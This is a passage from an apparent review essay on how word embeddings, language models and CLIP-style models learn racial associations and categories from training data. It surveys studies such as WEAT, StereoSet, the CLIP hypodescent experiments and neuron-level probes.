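Word2vec is a small neural network that predicts a missing word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and adjusts its vectors after each prediction to make the right answer more likely. It never calculates PMI, but in 2014 the computer scientists Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that it produces nearly the same result. In the ideal solution for the version they analysed, which is trained to distinguish a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random, multiplying a word's vector by a neighbour's vector gives the PMI of the two words minus a constant. The constant is the same for every pair, so "Jamal" would still score higher than "Greg"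 with "thug", and by the same amount. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster describe word2vec as, in effect, compressing a huge table of PMI values.

The compression also gives words with similar neighbours similar vectors, because each vector (500 numbers in Arseniev-Koehler and Foster's case) is too short to record a word's relation to every other word separately. A rare name that occurs near the same schools, sports and surnames as "Jamal" can therefore pick up that name's association with "thug" without ever occurring near the word.

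### Predicting the next word

Today's language models compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the text around it. They learn by predicting the next token, which may be a word or part of a word. At each position in the corpus, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Its penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

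The gradient is the amount by which the loss would change if a score rose slightly, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction. For this loss the gradient on a word's score has a very simple form. It is the word's probability minus 1 if the word came next, and just the word's probability if it did not. Averaged over every occurrence of the same context, this becomes:

average gradient = model's probability for the word − word's frequency in that context

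Suppose "Black" follows the opening "The suspect was a young" in 4 cases out of 100 in the corpus, while the model gives "Black" a probability of 0.01. The gradient is −0.99 in each of those 4 cases and +0.01 in each of the other 96. The total is −3.96 + 0.96 = −3, or −0.03 per case, so training raises the score. Once the model's probability reaches 0.04, the 4 upward pushes of 0.96 balance the 96 downward pushes of 0.04, and training stops changing the score.

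In real training, most long contexts occur only once, and a change that improves one prediction also alters many others, because the model uses the same internal numbers for all of them. The model therefore learns something closer to how often a word follows a given kind of context. This lets it write sensible new sentences, and also lets an association spread to sentences that are not in the corpus.

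The formula uses only the model's probability and the word's frequency, so it doesn't measure whether the sentence is true. If reporters mention a suspect's race more often when the suspect is Black, the model learns that habit, regardless of the crime figures. Unlike a table of PMI values, a large model can learn that the words "It is a myth that" change the meaning of what follows, but it learns this too from how people write after such words.

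Researchers can look for stereotypes in a language model by comparing the probabilities it gives to different sentences. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet, a 2021 test that gives each sentence a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless ending. One item on race begins "The Hispanic is usually" and offers "dirty", "clean" and "paper". GPT-2 and many other pretrained models tended to give the stereotyped versions a higher probability. A single item is weak evidence, because one adjective may be more common than the other and few people would write a sentence that begins like this one. A consistent tendency across many items is more convincing.

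The clearest evidence on whether models learn facts or habits of writing concerns gender, which researchers can count from pronouns and compare with official employment figures. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, studied OLMo 7B, whose full training corpus, Dolma, is public. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were rarer in the text than in the workforce. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". The base model followed the proportions in the corpus but mentioned women slightly less often still. If it had learned the facts of employment, it would have mentioned women more often than the corpus did.

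OLMo 3, a newer model from the same developers, fits less well. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found that its base version associated nearly all of 84 occupations with a higher share of women than labour statistics show. The corpus may have changed between the two models, but the prompts also differed. Thaler and colleagues used third-person sentences about a job, whereas Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model a first-person description and the opening of a life story. Women may be more common in personal stories about engineers than in news reports about them, and a model that matches frequencies within each kind of context would reproduce both patterns. How often two words appear together in a whole corpus is therefore only a rough guide to what a model will write. Gadhia and colleagues also found that word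 counts could not fully account for a change at a later stage of training, where a 7.7% surplus of female words in the data was too small to explain a further shift towards women.

### The association test

Before large language models existed, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) showed in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* that embeddings contain racial associations much like those psychologists find in people. *Science* published the paper in 2017. They modelled their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Many Americans are similarly quicker when European American names share a key with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant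 ones.

An embedding has no reaction times, so the Word Embedding Association Test uses cosines. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant words, it calculates:

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

A name whose average cosine is 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.20 with the unpleasant ones scores 0.10. To compare a set X of European American names with a set Y of African American names, the test takes the difference between their average scores and divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores of all the names vary:

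d = [ average s for X − average s for Y ] / standard deviation of s over all the names

If the European American names averaged 0.08 and the African American names −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the effect size d, which cannot exceed 2, would be 0.09 / 0.06 = 1.5. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers divide the names into two groups in other ways and see how often the gap is at least as large.

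Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to vectors that the makers of GloVe, another embedding program, had produced from 840 billion tokens of web text. The vocabulary had 2.2 million words, so a table of every pair of words would need nearly five trillion cells. The vectors compress that table into 660 million numbers.

European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41). The researchers also tested names from a hiring experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers matching résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. For these names, d was 1.50, or 1.28 with a different list of pleasant and unpleasant words. When Caliskan and colleagues repeated all their tests with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, every effect was again large and statistically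 significant.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Because d divides the gap between the two sets of names by the spread of the scores, a small but consistent gap can produce a large value. Caliskan and colleagues warn that their effect sizes do not mean the same thing as those from human tests, because the "subjects" are words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias. We therefore can't conclude from a d of 1.41 that the embedding is more prejudiced than people who score lower on the human test.

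The same vectors also contain accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the association of a job's name with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in 2015. This is compatible with what Thaler and colleagues found, because a correlation depends on the order and relative spacing of the occupations, not their overall level. Text can mention women too seldom in almost every job and still mention them more often among nurses than among carpenters. The scores for nurses reflect the labour market and the scores for names reflect contempt, but nothing in the embedding distinguishes the two, because training produced both in the same way.

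### Do people learn this way too?

Because a program with no body, interests or neighbours can acquire a racial bias from text, Caliskan and colleagues concluded that people may acquire some of their biases in the same way. They propose that researchers who want to explain an unjust decision should first rule out "unthinking reproduction of statistical regularities absorbed with language" before turning to explicit or institutional causes. They offer this explanation as a null hypothesis, a baseline that a more elaborate theory has to improve on, and do not expect it to be right in most cases.

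The explanation that a model learns regularities in text is a useful baseline, but it does not really compete with an institutional explanation of how those regularities arose. If newspapers wrote about black neighbourhoods mainly when there was a crime to report, then editors' decisions, and before them the segregation of housing, helped to form the language that readers later absorbed. Feagin and Elias would ask who owned those newspapers. A reader who repeated that language unthinkingly would be showing the kind of common sense that Omi and Winant described.

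The experiment shows that language contains enough information for a learner to acquire the association. It doesn't show that exposure to language causes prejudice in people, because prejudiced people would write the same text if they had learned their prejudice elsewhere. Caliskan and colleagues point out that African Americans who take the Implicit Association Test also tend to favour European American names, and they suggest that language conveys which group is dominant. But African Americans show the preference less strongly than European Americans do, and since both groups read and hear much the same English, something besides shared language must account for the difference.

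The sociologists Arseniev-Koehler and Foster use word2vec as a model of how people learn. They want to know how public culture, such as newspapers and television, becomes private culture, the meanings people carry in their heads. They argue that people form schemas, mental structures that fill in what a situation leaves out. For example, someone who hears about "a programmer" and pictures a man is using a schema.

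They argue that word2vec resembles a human learner. It processes text a few words at a time and learns a little from each excerpt. GloVe starts from a complete table of which words occur together, and a person who learned that way would have to remember every pairing and redo the whole calculation after each new conversation. Word2vec also learns by guessing and correcting its errors, as many psychologists think people do. Its learning rule is a general form of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of conditioning in which animals learn most from surprising events. Word2vec also spreads each meaning over many units, much as the brain seems to spread a concept over many neurons.

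Their demonstration concerns body weight. They trained word2vec on 103,581 *New York Times* articles published between 1980 and 2016. They found a direction for gender in the embedding by averaging the vectors of feminine words and of masculine words separately, then subtracting one average from the other. They built directions for morality, health and social class in the same way. Each direction correctly sorted between 92% and 98% of test words that were not used to build it. They then trained 25 more models, each on a random 90% of the articles, and accepted a finding only if it appeared in all 25.

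"Obese", "overweight" and "obesity" were all associated more with women, immorality, illness and low social class. "Slender" was associated with morality, health and high class, but "thin" tended to be associated with immorality and had no consistent link with health or class. Few reporters would have set out to teach readers that slender people are more moral than thin people. The difference comes from which words writers use in which stories, which is close to what Omi and Winant meant by learning without obvious teaching.

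Arseniev-Koehler and Foster are frank about the limits of the analogy:

- Word2vec begins with random numbers, whereas people bring a lifetime of schemas to anything they read.
- It gives each word one vector, so "fat" in a recipe and "fat" as an insult become a single blurred meaning.
- It learns only from text, and in this case from one newspaper, while people also have television, songs and advertisements.
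- They did not compare the model's associations about obesity with those of actual readers. They relied on earlier studies that had found a match between embeddings and people's associations on other subjects.
- A single line between two poles may suit gender stereotypes better than race, which might need a more complex structure.

The missing comparison with readers matters most for Arseniev-Koehler and Foster's argument, because without it the study shows only what someone could learn from the *Times*. The experiments on children also give some reason to doubt the argument. Four-year-olds formed an opinion of the Lups from a single short story, while the study covered only words that occurred at least 40 times. Word2vec would also have linked the Lups with eating, which neither children nor adults did. Prediction and correction may well be part of how people learn about groups, but they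 can't be all of it.

### From the corpus to the model

If the associations come from text, they should vary with a model's training data and change little with its design. The largest test of this involves CLIP models, which learn from captioned images and represent images and text in one embedding space. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests, some comparing European Americans with African Americans, on 131 CLIP models spanning 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. The choice of dataset predicted a model's bias better than any other choice its developers made, and architecture made very little difference.

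Different data therefore produce different associations with racial groups. The result also shows that developers influence these associations even when they write nothing about race. Some had used another neural network to select "high-quality" pairs of images and captions, and their models performed better on standard tasks but also tended to be more biased. A filter designed to remove poor data can therefore strengthen a stereotype unintentionally.

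Filters also affect whose writing a text model learns from. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open corpora and found that African American Language, the variety of English associated with Black Americans, made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the automated filters they tested were more likely to keep texts in White Mainstream English than texts in African American Language. More than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4, a widely used corpus, may reinforce harmful stereotypes or be inappropriate for a model to generate. If racial etiquette is the mixture Omi and Winant describe, the subordinated groups' share of it in these corpora is very small, at least as far as dialect shows who is speaking.

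Some biases also transfer more readily than others. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models for the snap judgements that people make about strangers' faces. The more widely people in a society shared a bias, the more strongly the models reflected it. One would expect this, because training averages over millions of examples and the prejudices peculiar to individual writers tend to cancel out. Judgements about things that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in the models with the largest training dataset. The biases these models absorb are common sense in that many people share them, and models trained on more data absorb them in finer detail.

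Associations in the data itself are harder to measure because captions seldom mention race. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in a public dataset of 400 million captioned images. It then compared the mix of people in images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words with the mix in the whole dataset. The right-hand column of the table converts the paper's figures to the PMI scale, on which chance is 0 and the invented "Jamal" example scored 2.

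| Apparent race or ethnicity | Change in share when the caption has a crime word | Approximate PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.6 |
| Black | +51% | 0.6 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.3 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.3 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.2 |
| White | −22% | −0.4 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.4 |

A caption with the word "murder" may describe a victim, a detective or an actor, so these rates don't measure how often captions accuse people. The labels are also uncertain. Two human annotators agreed with each other about race only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier, and more than half of the people in the dataset got the label "unclear". But a model that learns from co-occurrence does not adjust for any of this, and labelling errors can't easily explain such a wide gap between Middle Eastern and White people.

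Girrbach and colleagues also identified the topics with the highest PMI for each group. For Black men these included basketball, football and assault or injury, and for Middle Eastern men they included Islam, weapons and the military. For White men they included men's health, ageing and management. Topics like ageing apply to people of every race, and Girrbach and colleagues take their appearance here as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. A model learns this association of White people with ordinary life as well as the associations of other groups with violence or sport, which are easier to notice.

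The researchers tested how much of this reaches the models by comparing about 2,600 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", in the data and in models trained on the same or similar data. The proportion of women in the images paired with a word predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in both CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The rest may come from indirect links between words or from amplification by the models. The same test was inconclusive for race because too few categories appeared with people who were not White. Racial bias is well documented in both the data and the models, but nobody has yet measured the link between them as precisely as for gender.

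Such models, like the people Omi and Winant describe, use the associations they have absorbed, at least when they retrieve images or text. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how close images of Black, White and Asian men and women were to pleasant and unpleasant words in three models' embeddings. They then had the models retrieve text for the images and images for the text. Across 114 analyses, the bias in the embeddings had an average correlation of 0.83 with the bias in what the models retrieved. Some correlation is expected because retrieval uses the same embedding, but its strength varied between groups.

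### When the associations form, and which texts cause them

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so researchers could in principle watch a stereotype develop. Nobody appears to have done this for a racial stereotype during the pretraining of a text model. The closest result comes from *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024), which studied models that learn from recorded speech. Their bias scores usually settled on a positive value after 30,000 to 60,000 training steps and tended to be more pronounced late in pretraining. Text models may develop differently, since speech also conveys accent and tone of voice.

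Comparisons between the end of pretraining and later stages are more common. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary preferences in OLMo 3. When they asked a version of the model to choose a random popular butterfly, it output "Monarch" 30 times out of 30, and in 93% of cases when they disguised the question, for instance as a choice of picture for a birthday invitation. When they asked for a random number, it output "42" in 73% of cases, but in only 13% when they put the question in other forms. They call a preference deep if it persists under such rewording and shallow if it does not.

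The base model had a deep preference on 9.8% of 4,442 questions and the final version on 12.6%, while shallow preferences rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Most deep preferences therefore seem to come from pretraining. The study did not test any social groups, and a fondness for monarch butterflies is very different from a racial stereotype. But if stereotypes behave the same way, those a model absorbed from its corpus should be the ones that reappear however a user words the question.

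Tracing an association to particular documents is even harder. Researchers have mostly tried influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without a particular document. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) uses this method to link a stereotyped answer from a small model, dolly-v2-3b, to passages in the Pile, the open corpus used to pretrain it. This is a single example. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers fitted part of it on about a third of one per cent of the corpus.

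A document may also get a high influence score because it shares some feature with the model's answer other than the property being studied. For example, if the answer is a hostile sentence about a Black suspect, the method might return police reports simply because they are police reports, including some that never mention race. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not check whether the top-scoring documents had the property in question.

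An association may often have no single source document. Vo and colleagues searched the examples from OLMo 3's first stage of post-training for the source of each preference, and could trace only a small fraction to a single example. Pretraining corpora are far larger, and an association such as the one between "Jamal" and "thug" could come from thousands of sentences by different writers, in which case removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

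## Does a model learn how to classify people by race, or only what is said about each group?

Language models learn much of what people say about each racial group, but there is much less evidence that they learn rules for deciding who belongs to which group. Omi and Winant wrote about how people learn such rules, for example that the child of a black mother and a white father is black, whereas the experiments on embeddings and captions measured associations.

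Researchers need mixed or disputed cases to test which rule a person or a model follows when classifying people by race, because different rules give the same answer in easy cases. People who classify by ancestry, skin colour or self-identification will all agree about a dark-skinned man with two black parents who calls himself black. They may disagree about Susie Phipps, who considered herself white and had a black ancestor. Few researchers have used such cases to test whether a model has learned a rule.

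### Morphed faces

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) reports the main experiment with racially mixed cases. It tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. To classify a photograph, a user writes several labels, and CLIP picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's. CLIP's developers did not label the race of each person in the training images, so any racial categories in the model came from the captions.

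Wolfe and colleagues suspected hypodescent because of a result that CLIP's developers had reported. CLIP assigned the label "White" to only 58.3% of the people whom human annotators had labelled White, but its labels matched the annotators' for 91.3% of the people in other groups.

The researchers started with photographs of American volunteers who had stated their own race. They used an image generator to blend the face of a Black, Asian or Latino volunteer into that of a White volunteer over 21 images, changing the mixture by five percentage points each time. They made 1,000 series for each of six pairings, always blending women with women and men with men. For each image, they compared CLIP's scores for two labels, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person". The table shows how often the minority label scored higher.

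| Faces | 75% minority | 50% minority | 25% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina–White women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
| Black–White women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Black–White men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian–White men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino–White men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

At the midpoint, CLIP gave most of the women's faces the minority label. It also gave that label to a slim majority of the Black–White men's faces, but it labelled men's faces in the other two groups "White" slightly more often.

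Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP had learned hypodescent, but the details match the American rule poorly. The one-drop rule was about African ancestry, so the Black–White series should lean furthest towards the minority label, but it leaned least among the women. When a face was a quarter Black, CLIP chose "White" for 81% of the women and 89% of the men. Proportions of a face aren't equivalent to proportions of ancestry, but a rule anything like Louisiana's 1/32 would have put the boundary much nearer the White end. The human experiment that inspired this one, by the psychologist Arnold Ho and colleagues, also found that Americans applied hypodescent more strongly to men than to women, whereas CLIP applied it more strongly to women.

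### A learned rule or a rare word?

The pattern may have a simpler cause than a rule. English speakers often mention race only when a person is not white. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, based a test of language models on this contrast between labelled groups and an unlabelled default group. If caption writers have the same habit, CLIP had few labelled examples of "a photo of a White person" and would treat the phrase much like "a photo of a person".

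Wolfe and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. As the men's faces changed from Black to White, their average cosine with the "Black" label fell, but their average cosine with "White" hardly moved and stayed close to the figure for "person". Across the six pairings, an image's match with "White" had a correlation of between 0.60 and 0.82 with its match with "person". For the minority labels the correlation was between 0.11 and 0.40. CLIP's choice between two labels was therefore close to a test with a fixed threshold:

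choose "Black" if cosine(image, "Black") > c

The cosine with "White" is nearly constant, and nothing in CLIP's training ensures that the cosine with "Black" will cross that value exactly when a face is half Black. If the cosine with "Black" is still higher when the face is mostly White, the result looks like hypodescent, even though the model contains no rule about people of mixed ancestry.

The developers' earlier result suggests the same thing. A weak "White" label would explain why the model withheld it from people whom annotators saw as simply White, whereas a rule about mixed ancestry would not. Some of those people may instead have received labels such as "Latino" or "Middle Eastern", which overlap with "White" in American usage.

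The rarity of the word "White" cannot fully explain the result, because the label was the same for both sexes but only the women's mixed faces leaned strongly towards the minority label. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that captions describe women's looks more often than men's, which could make CLIP more sensitive to women's features, and that the training images include too few women of colour. Rarity may also affect people's judgements. The psychologist Jamin Halberstadt and colleagues argue that people pay most attention to features they first saw later in life and still rarely see, so a mixed face looks to them like a minority face. But Ho and colleagues also showed people family trees, and their participants tended to classify someone with one Black and one White parent as Black. That result is better evidence of a rule about descent, because a family tree has no unusual features to notice,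 and the CLIP experiment included no comparable test.

CLIP's associations don't explain its classifications either. In the Black–White series, faces that matched the "Black" label more closely also matched unpleasant words more closely (the correlation was 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women). In the Asian–White series the correlation was negative, so the faces that best matched "Asian" were closer to pleasant words. If low status caused CLIP to put mixed faces in the minority category, that tendency should be strongest where the associations were worst, but it was strongest for Asian–White women.

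The choice of labels also affects how CLIP classifies people. When Wolfe and colleagues added "mixed race" to the options, it was on average the best match for the faces in the middle of the Black–White male series. The match was stronger for faces nearer the Black end and did not peak at the midpoint, so this doesn't mean that CLIP had detected a mixture. An earlier audit, *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), found that new options could change other classifications just as much. With labels for race and gender, crime, and animals, CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 29.5% of people who looked 10 to 19 years old. Adding the label "child" cut this to 14.7%.

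The experiment is therefore weak evidence that CLIP learned hypodescent, but good evidence that ordinary habits of description can shift a racial boundary. Caption writers who leave out the word "white" do not mean to teach anything about mixed ancestry, but together they may have produced a model that assigns many mixed faces to the minority group. If so, models trained on captions that mention whiteness more often should do this less, which one could test with the 131 CLIP models that Ghate and colleagues compared.

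### Newer models and fixed labels

Wolfe and colleagues tested only one version of CLIP, and nobody seems to have repeated their morphing experiment on the much more capable models that now interpret images. Researchers more often test whether a model's labels match a dataset's. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, matched the dataset's label for 75.4% of faces when choosing among six races. *FaceXBench* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, including one about which images show people "of Southeast Asian descent", although a photograph shows only what someone looks like. A high score on such tests means that a model reproduces the annotators' usual judgements, but it gives little evidence of how the model would classify people on whom the annotators disagreed.

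Work on text has the same weakness. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* covers 79 papers on language technology that discuss race, and finds that most treat it as a fixed label with one correct value. Field and colleagues counted 47 classification schemes in these papers. Twenty had only two categories, Black and White, and only 13 had four or more. Researchers most often identified race by a person's name (11 schemes) or by explicit words such as "black" (10), while six schemes relied on what people said about themselves.

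Later papers seldom mention how the names were chosen. Many come from a 1998 study in which introductory psychology students judged whether names were more likely to belong to White or Black Americans. Caliskan and colleagues dropped some of the African American names because they were too rare in their corpus, and other researchers reused the shortened list. The large effects found with these names are real, but they concern names that were common in the corpus and that a group of students thought sounded Black.

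Tests that use two categories and typical names can detect associations, because a model that favours "Greg" over "Jamal" has a bias whatever the two men's ancestry. But they don't help find the rules a model uses to classify people by race, because they always produce a two-category picture, whether or not the model could have produced a finer one.

Better labelling can make the problem worse by removing images of racially ambiguous people, which would show where one category ends and another begins. Girrbach and colleagues accept that no set of racial categories can be objectively valid. To train their classifier, they searched for images with keywords such as "India" and kept an image only if three models gave the same racial label and that label matched the keyword. This removes many errors, but it also removes the ambiguous cases.

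*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), which had language models invent workers in 41 occupations, gives some evidence of how they classify people. US labour statistics count Hispanic origin separately from race, so one worker can be both Hispanic and White. The study estimates the overlap by adding the percentages for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers and subtracting 100. If these were 78, 12, 6 and 18, the total would be 114 and the overlap 14%. The models rarely gave an invented worker both a Hispanic label and a racial one.

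The government's rule is easy to find in print, but the models' output was closer to popular usage. In surveys that Field and colleagues cite, two-thirds of Hispanic Americans consider being Hispanic part of their racial background. A model that learned from how people talk would probably treat "Hispanic" as an alternative to "White". Giving only one label may also just be brevity, since people rarely give both when they describe a colleague.

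### Names, languages and places as cues

Most text never states anyone's race, so a model that classifies people has to do it from racial cues, the details from which readers infer race. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) shows how much information a first name can carry. It uses Florida voter records, in which 27.4 million people with 447,170 different first names reported their own race, to calculate:

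likelihood of a race given a name = people with that name and race / all people with that name

If 700 of 1,000 voters called Jamal identified as Black, the likelihood that a voter with that name identifies as Black would be 0.7. A language model can get similar information from the words around a name in its training text, without a table of such counts.

Several weak cues to a character's race can combine into stronger evidence. Suppose that one person in eight is Black, which makes the odds 1 to 7. The character's first name is four times as common among Black people as among others, which raises the odds to 4 to 7, or 36%. The character also lives in a neighbourhood where Black people are three times as likely to live as others. If the two cues are independent within each group, the odds become 12 to 7, or 63%. Together the cues make "Black" the better guess, although neither mentions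 race or would be enough alone.

Cues also depend on time and place. Field and colleagues cite evidence that Black and white American parents did not give their children distinctly different names before the 1970s, so a name that suggests race in a story set today may not do so in one set in 1950. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which had models speak as members of different groups, reports that the models occasionally interpreted surnames in unintended ways. They also switched to another language, but only when the persona was Hispanic. The models apparently associated the category closely with that language, although many Hispanic Americans speak mainly English.

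### Inside three language models

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for racial cues inside three small open models that had been through post-training. They chose Llama-3.1-8B from the United States, Mistral-7B from France and Qwen2.5-7B from China because the models' developers work in different countries.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds something to a running list of numbers. Much of what it adds comes from thousands of small units, often called neurons. Each unit has a fixed output vector and an activation that depends on the text:

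contribution of a unit = activation × output vector

Hu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers which racial group a text is about. This gave them a direction for each group. They then searched the last four layers for units whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as one of these, and checked which words each unit made more likely. They used machine-written toxic statements about minorities and sentences from American hospital notes. Some notes stated the patient's race, while others gave only indirect cues, such as a need for a Spanish interpreter.

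The units promote racial labels, countries, languages and surnames. One unit in Llama promotes "Li", "Huang" and "Wang", and another promotes "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Mississippi". All three models have units near the Native American direction that promote words such as "colonial". A unit in Qwen, a Chinese developer's model, promotes "racist", "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation", so what the model has learned about Black people includes American racial history.

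Some of this neatness comes from the method, because the researchers kept only units whose words clearly fitted the group. The units matched their groups less closely when Hu and colleagues measured what activates them. The Llama and Qwen units for Latino people responded most strongly to text about Latino people, but the units for Asian and Native American people were much less selective.

The researchers then gave the models hospital sentences with only indirect cues and asked whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. Qwen made 36 errors and Mistral 21. Llama made 413, which included labelling 395 of the 537 White patients Asian. Russian was the most common language among the White patients whose language was recorded, so many of these errors probably involved Russian speakers. Llama has units that promote "Russian" and "Moscow", but these did not lead it to follow the American convention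 that Russian immigrants usually count as white. The other two models mostly followed that convention, which is modest evidence that a text model can learn how one country assigns foreigners to its racial categories.

To test whether the units affected these answers, Hu and colleagues reversed the units in cases the models had got wrong. They multiplied positive activations by −5, so a unit that had added its output vector now subtracted five times as much, and they made negative activations five times larger. Reversing the units tied to explicit racial labels removed the most common wrong answer in every model. Qwen then got all of these cases right, Llama about 80% and Mistral 75%. Reversing the units tied to countries and languages worked less well, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. Stronger changes damaged the models, and at a factor of 20 Qwen gave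 no usable answer in 63% of cases.

The units clearly influence the answers, but the high correction rates do not show that the model came to understand the sentence better. There were only three options, and nearly all of Llama's errors were "Asian" for a White patient. Suppressing the word "Asian" near the end of the network leaves two options, one of which is right.

Nothing in these results resembles a rule of descent, but the study could hardly have found one, since it had no patients of mixed ancestry and asked for a single label. It found loose associations among names, places, languages and history, from which a model can often guess the category that Americans would use. These associations are more than a set of stereotypes, but they are far from enough to explain why Phipps was classified as black in Louisiana.

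### Sorting people without naming race

The media scholars Thao Phan and Scott Wark argue in *What personalisation can do for you!* (2021) that data systems can create racial groups without any category called race. Their main example is Facebook, which until August 2020 let American advertisers choose audiences with an "ethnic affinity" for African American, US Hispanic or Asian American culture. Facebook did not ask users for their race. Its software assigned affinities based on behaviour, such as what users liked, and the company insisted that an affinity showed a person's interests and not their ethnicity. In 2016, journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica showed that an advertiser could target house hunters and exclude everyone with one of these affinities, which meant that advertisers could use the categories for racial segregation whatever Facebook called them.

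Removing the categories did not end the problem, because other data that correlate with race can serve as proxies for it. In a study that Phan and Wark cite, 98% of the users whom Facebook listed as interested in the newspaper *Nuestro Diario* also had the Hispanic affinity. An advertiser could reach or exclude much the same people by choosing the newspaper.

In *Racial formations as data formations* (2021), Phan and Wark claim that race now emerges as "an epiphenomenon", or by-product, "of processes of classifying and sorting". They take the phrase "racial formations" from Omi and Winant. In their summary of the article, they argue that these processes produce new racial formations as well as reproducing old ones, and that people may struggle to contest groupings they cannot see.

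The part of the argument about proxies fits language models well. If a developer deleted every racial label from a corpus, the names, neighbourhoods and dialects would remain, and a model could still learn to treat people differently based on them. Research on gender suggests that deletion might achieve little. Field and colleagues describe a study that removed names and pronouns from people's biographies and found that a program still guessed occupations unequally well for men and women.

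The claim that race emerges without a named category fits language models less well. People often write about race by name, and a language model learns the names along with the cues. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the units tied to explicit labels influenced the answers more than those tied to countries and languages, although the question asked for a label. Facebook's case doesn't fully fit Phan and Wark's theory either, since somebody at the company had to name the category "African American."

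Whether language models form new racial groupings is an open question. Hu and colleagues trained their probes to find familiar groups and found them, but this method would miss a cluster of people for whom English has no word. Phan and Wark's account may become more accurate as assistants use past conversations to adapt to individual users, which is closer to what Facebook did.

### Taking American categories abroad

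Brazil is a good place to check whether models carry American racial categories into other societies, because its census asks people for their colour and the main categories differ from American ones. According to *Assessing student's achievement gap between ethnic groups in Brazil* (2018), 47.7% of Brazilians described themselves as White in 2010, 7.6% as Black and 43.1% as *pardo*, a broad category that includes people of mixed white, black and indigenous ancestry. A system that recognised only Black and White people would have no accurate label for more than two-fifths of the country.

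The available tests of models tend to build in this mistake. *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) tested which countries four image-and-text models matched with photographs of people from six racial groups, using a list of ten countries for each group. Brazil was on the lists for White, Latino and Black people, but *pardo* was not one of the groups. One model, BLIP-2, matched 67% of White faces with the United States. It matched 80% of Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo, although the list for Black people also included the United States and Brazil. OpenCLIP favoured Ethiopia and Brazil for Black faces.

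These results show that models link race to nationality in ways that population figures don't justify. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan, which also found that models like CLIP associate being American with being white. But in these experiments, the researchers started with their own racial groups and tested how models linked them to countries. To learn whether a model imposes American categories on Brazilians, researchers would have to start with Brazilians and see which categories it uses.

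Language may matter. Arnold and colleagues, for example, found different responses to "Black" and the Spanish *negro*. This could mean that a model's American habits weaken in other languages, or only that its post-training on race was mostly in English. Hu and colleagues' study cannot resolve this because, although its models came from three countries, the hospital notes and their racial labels were American.

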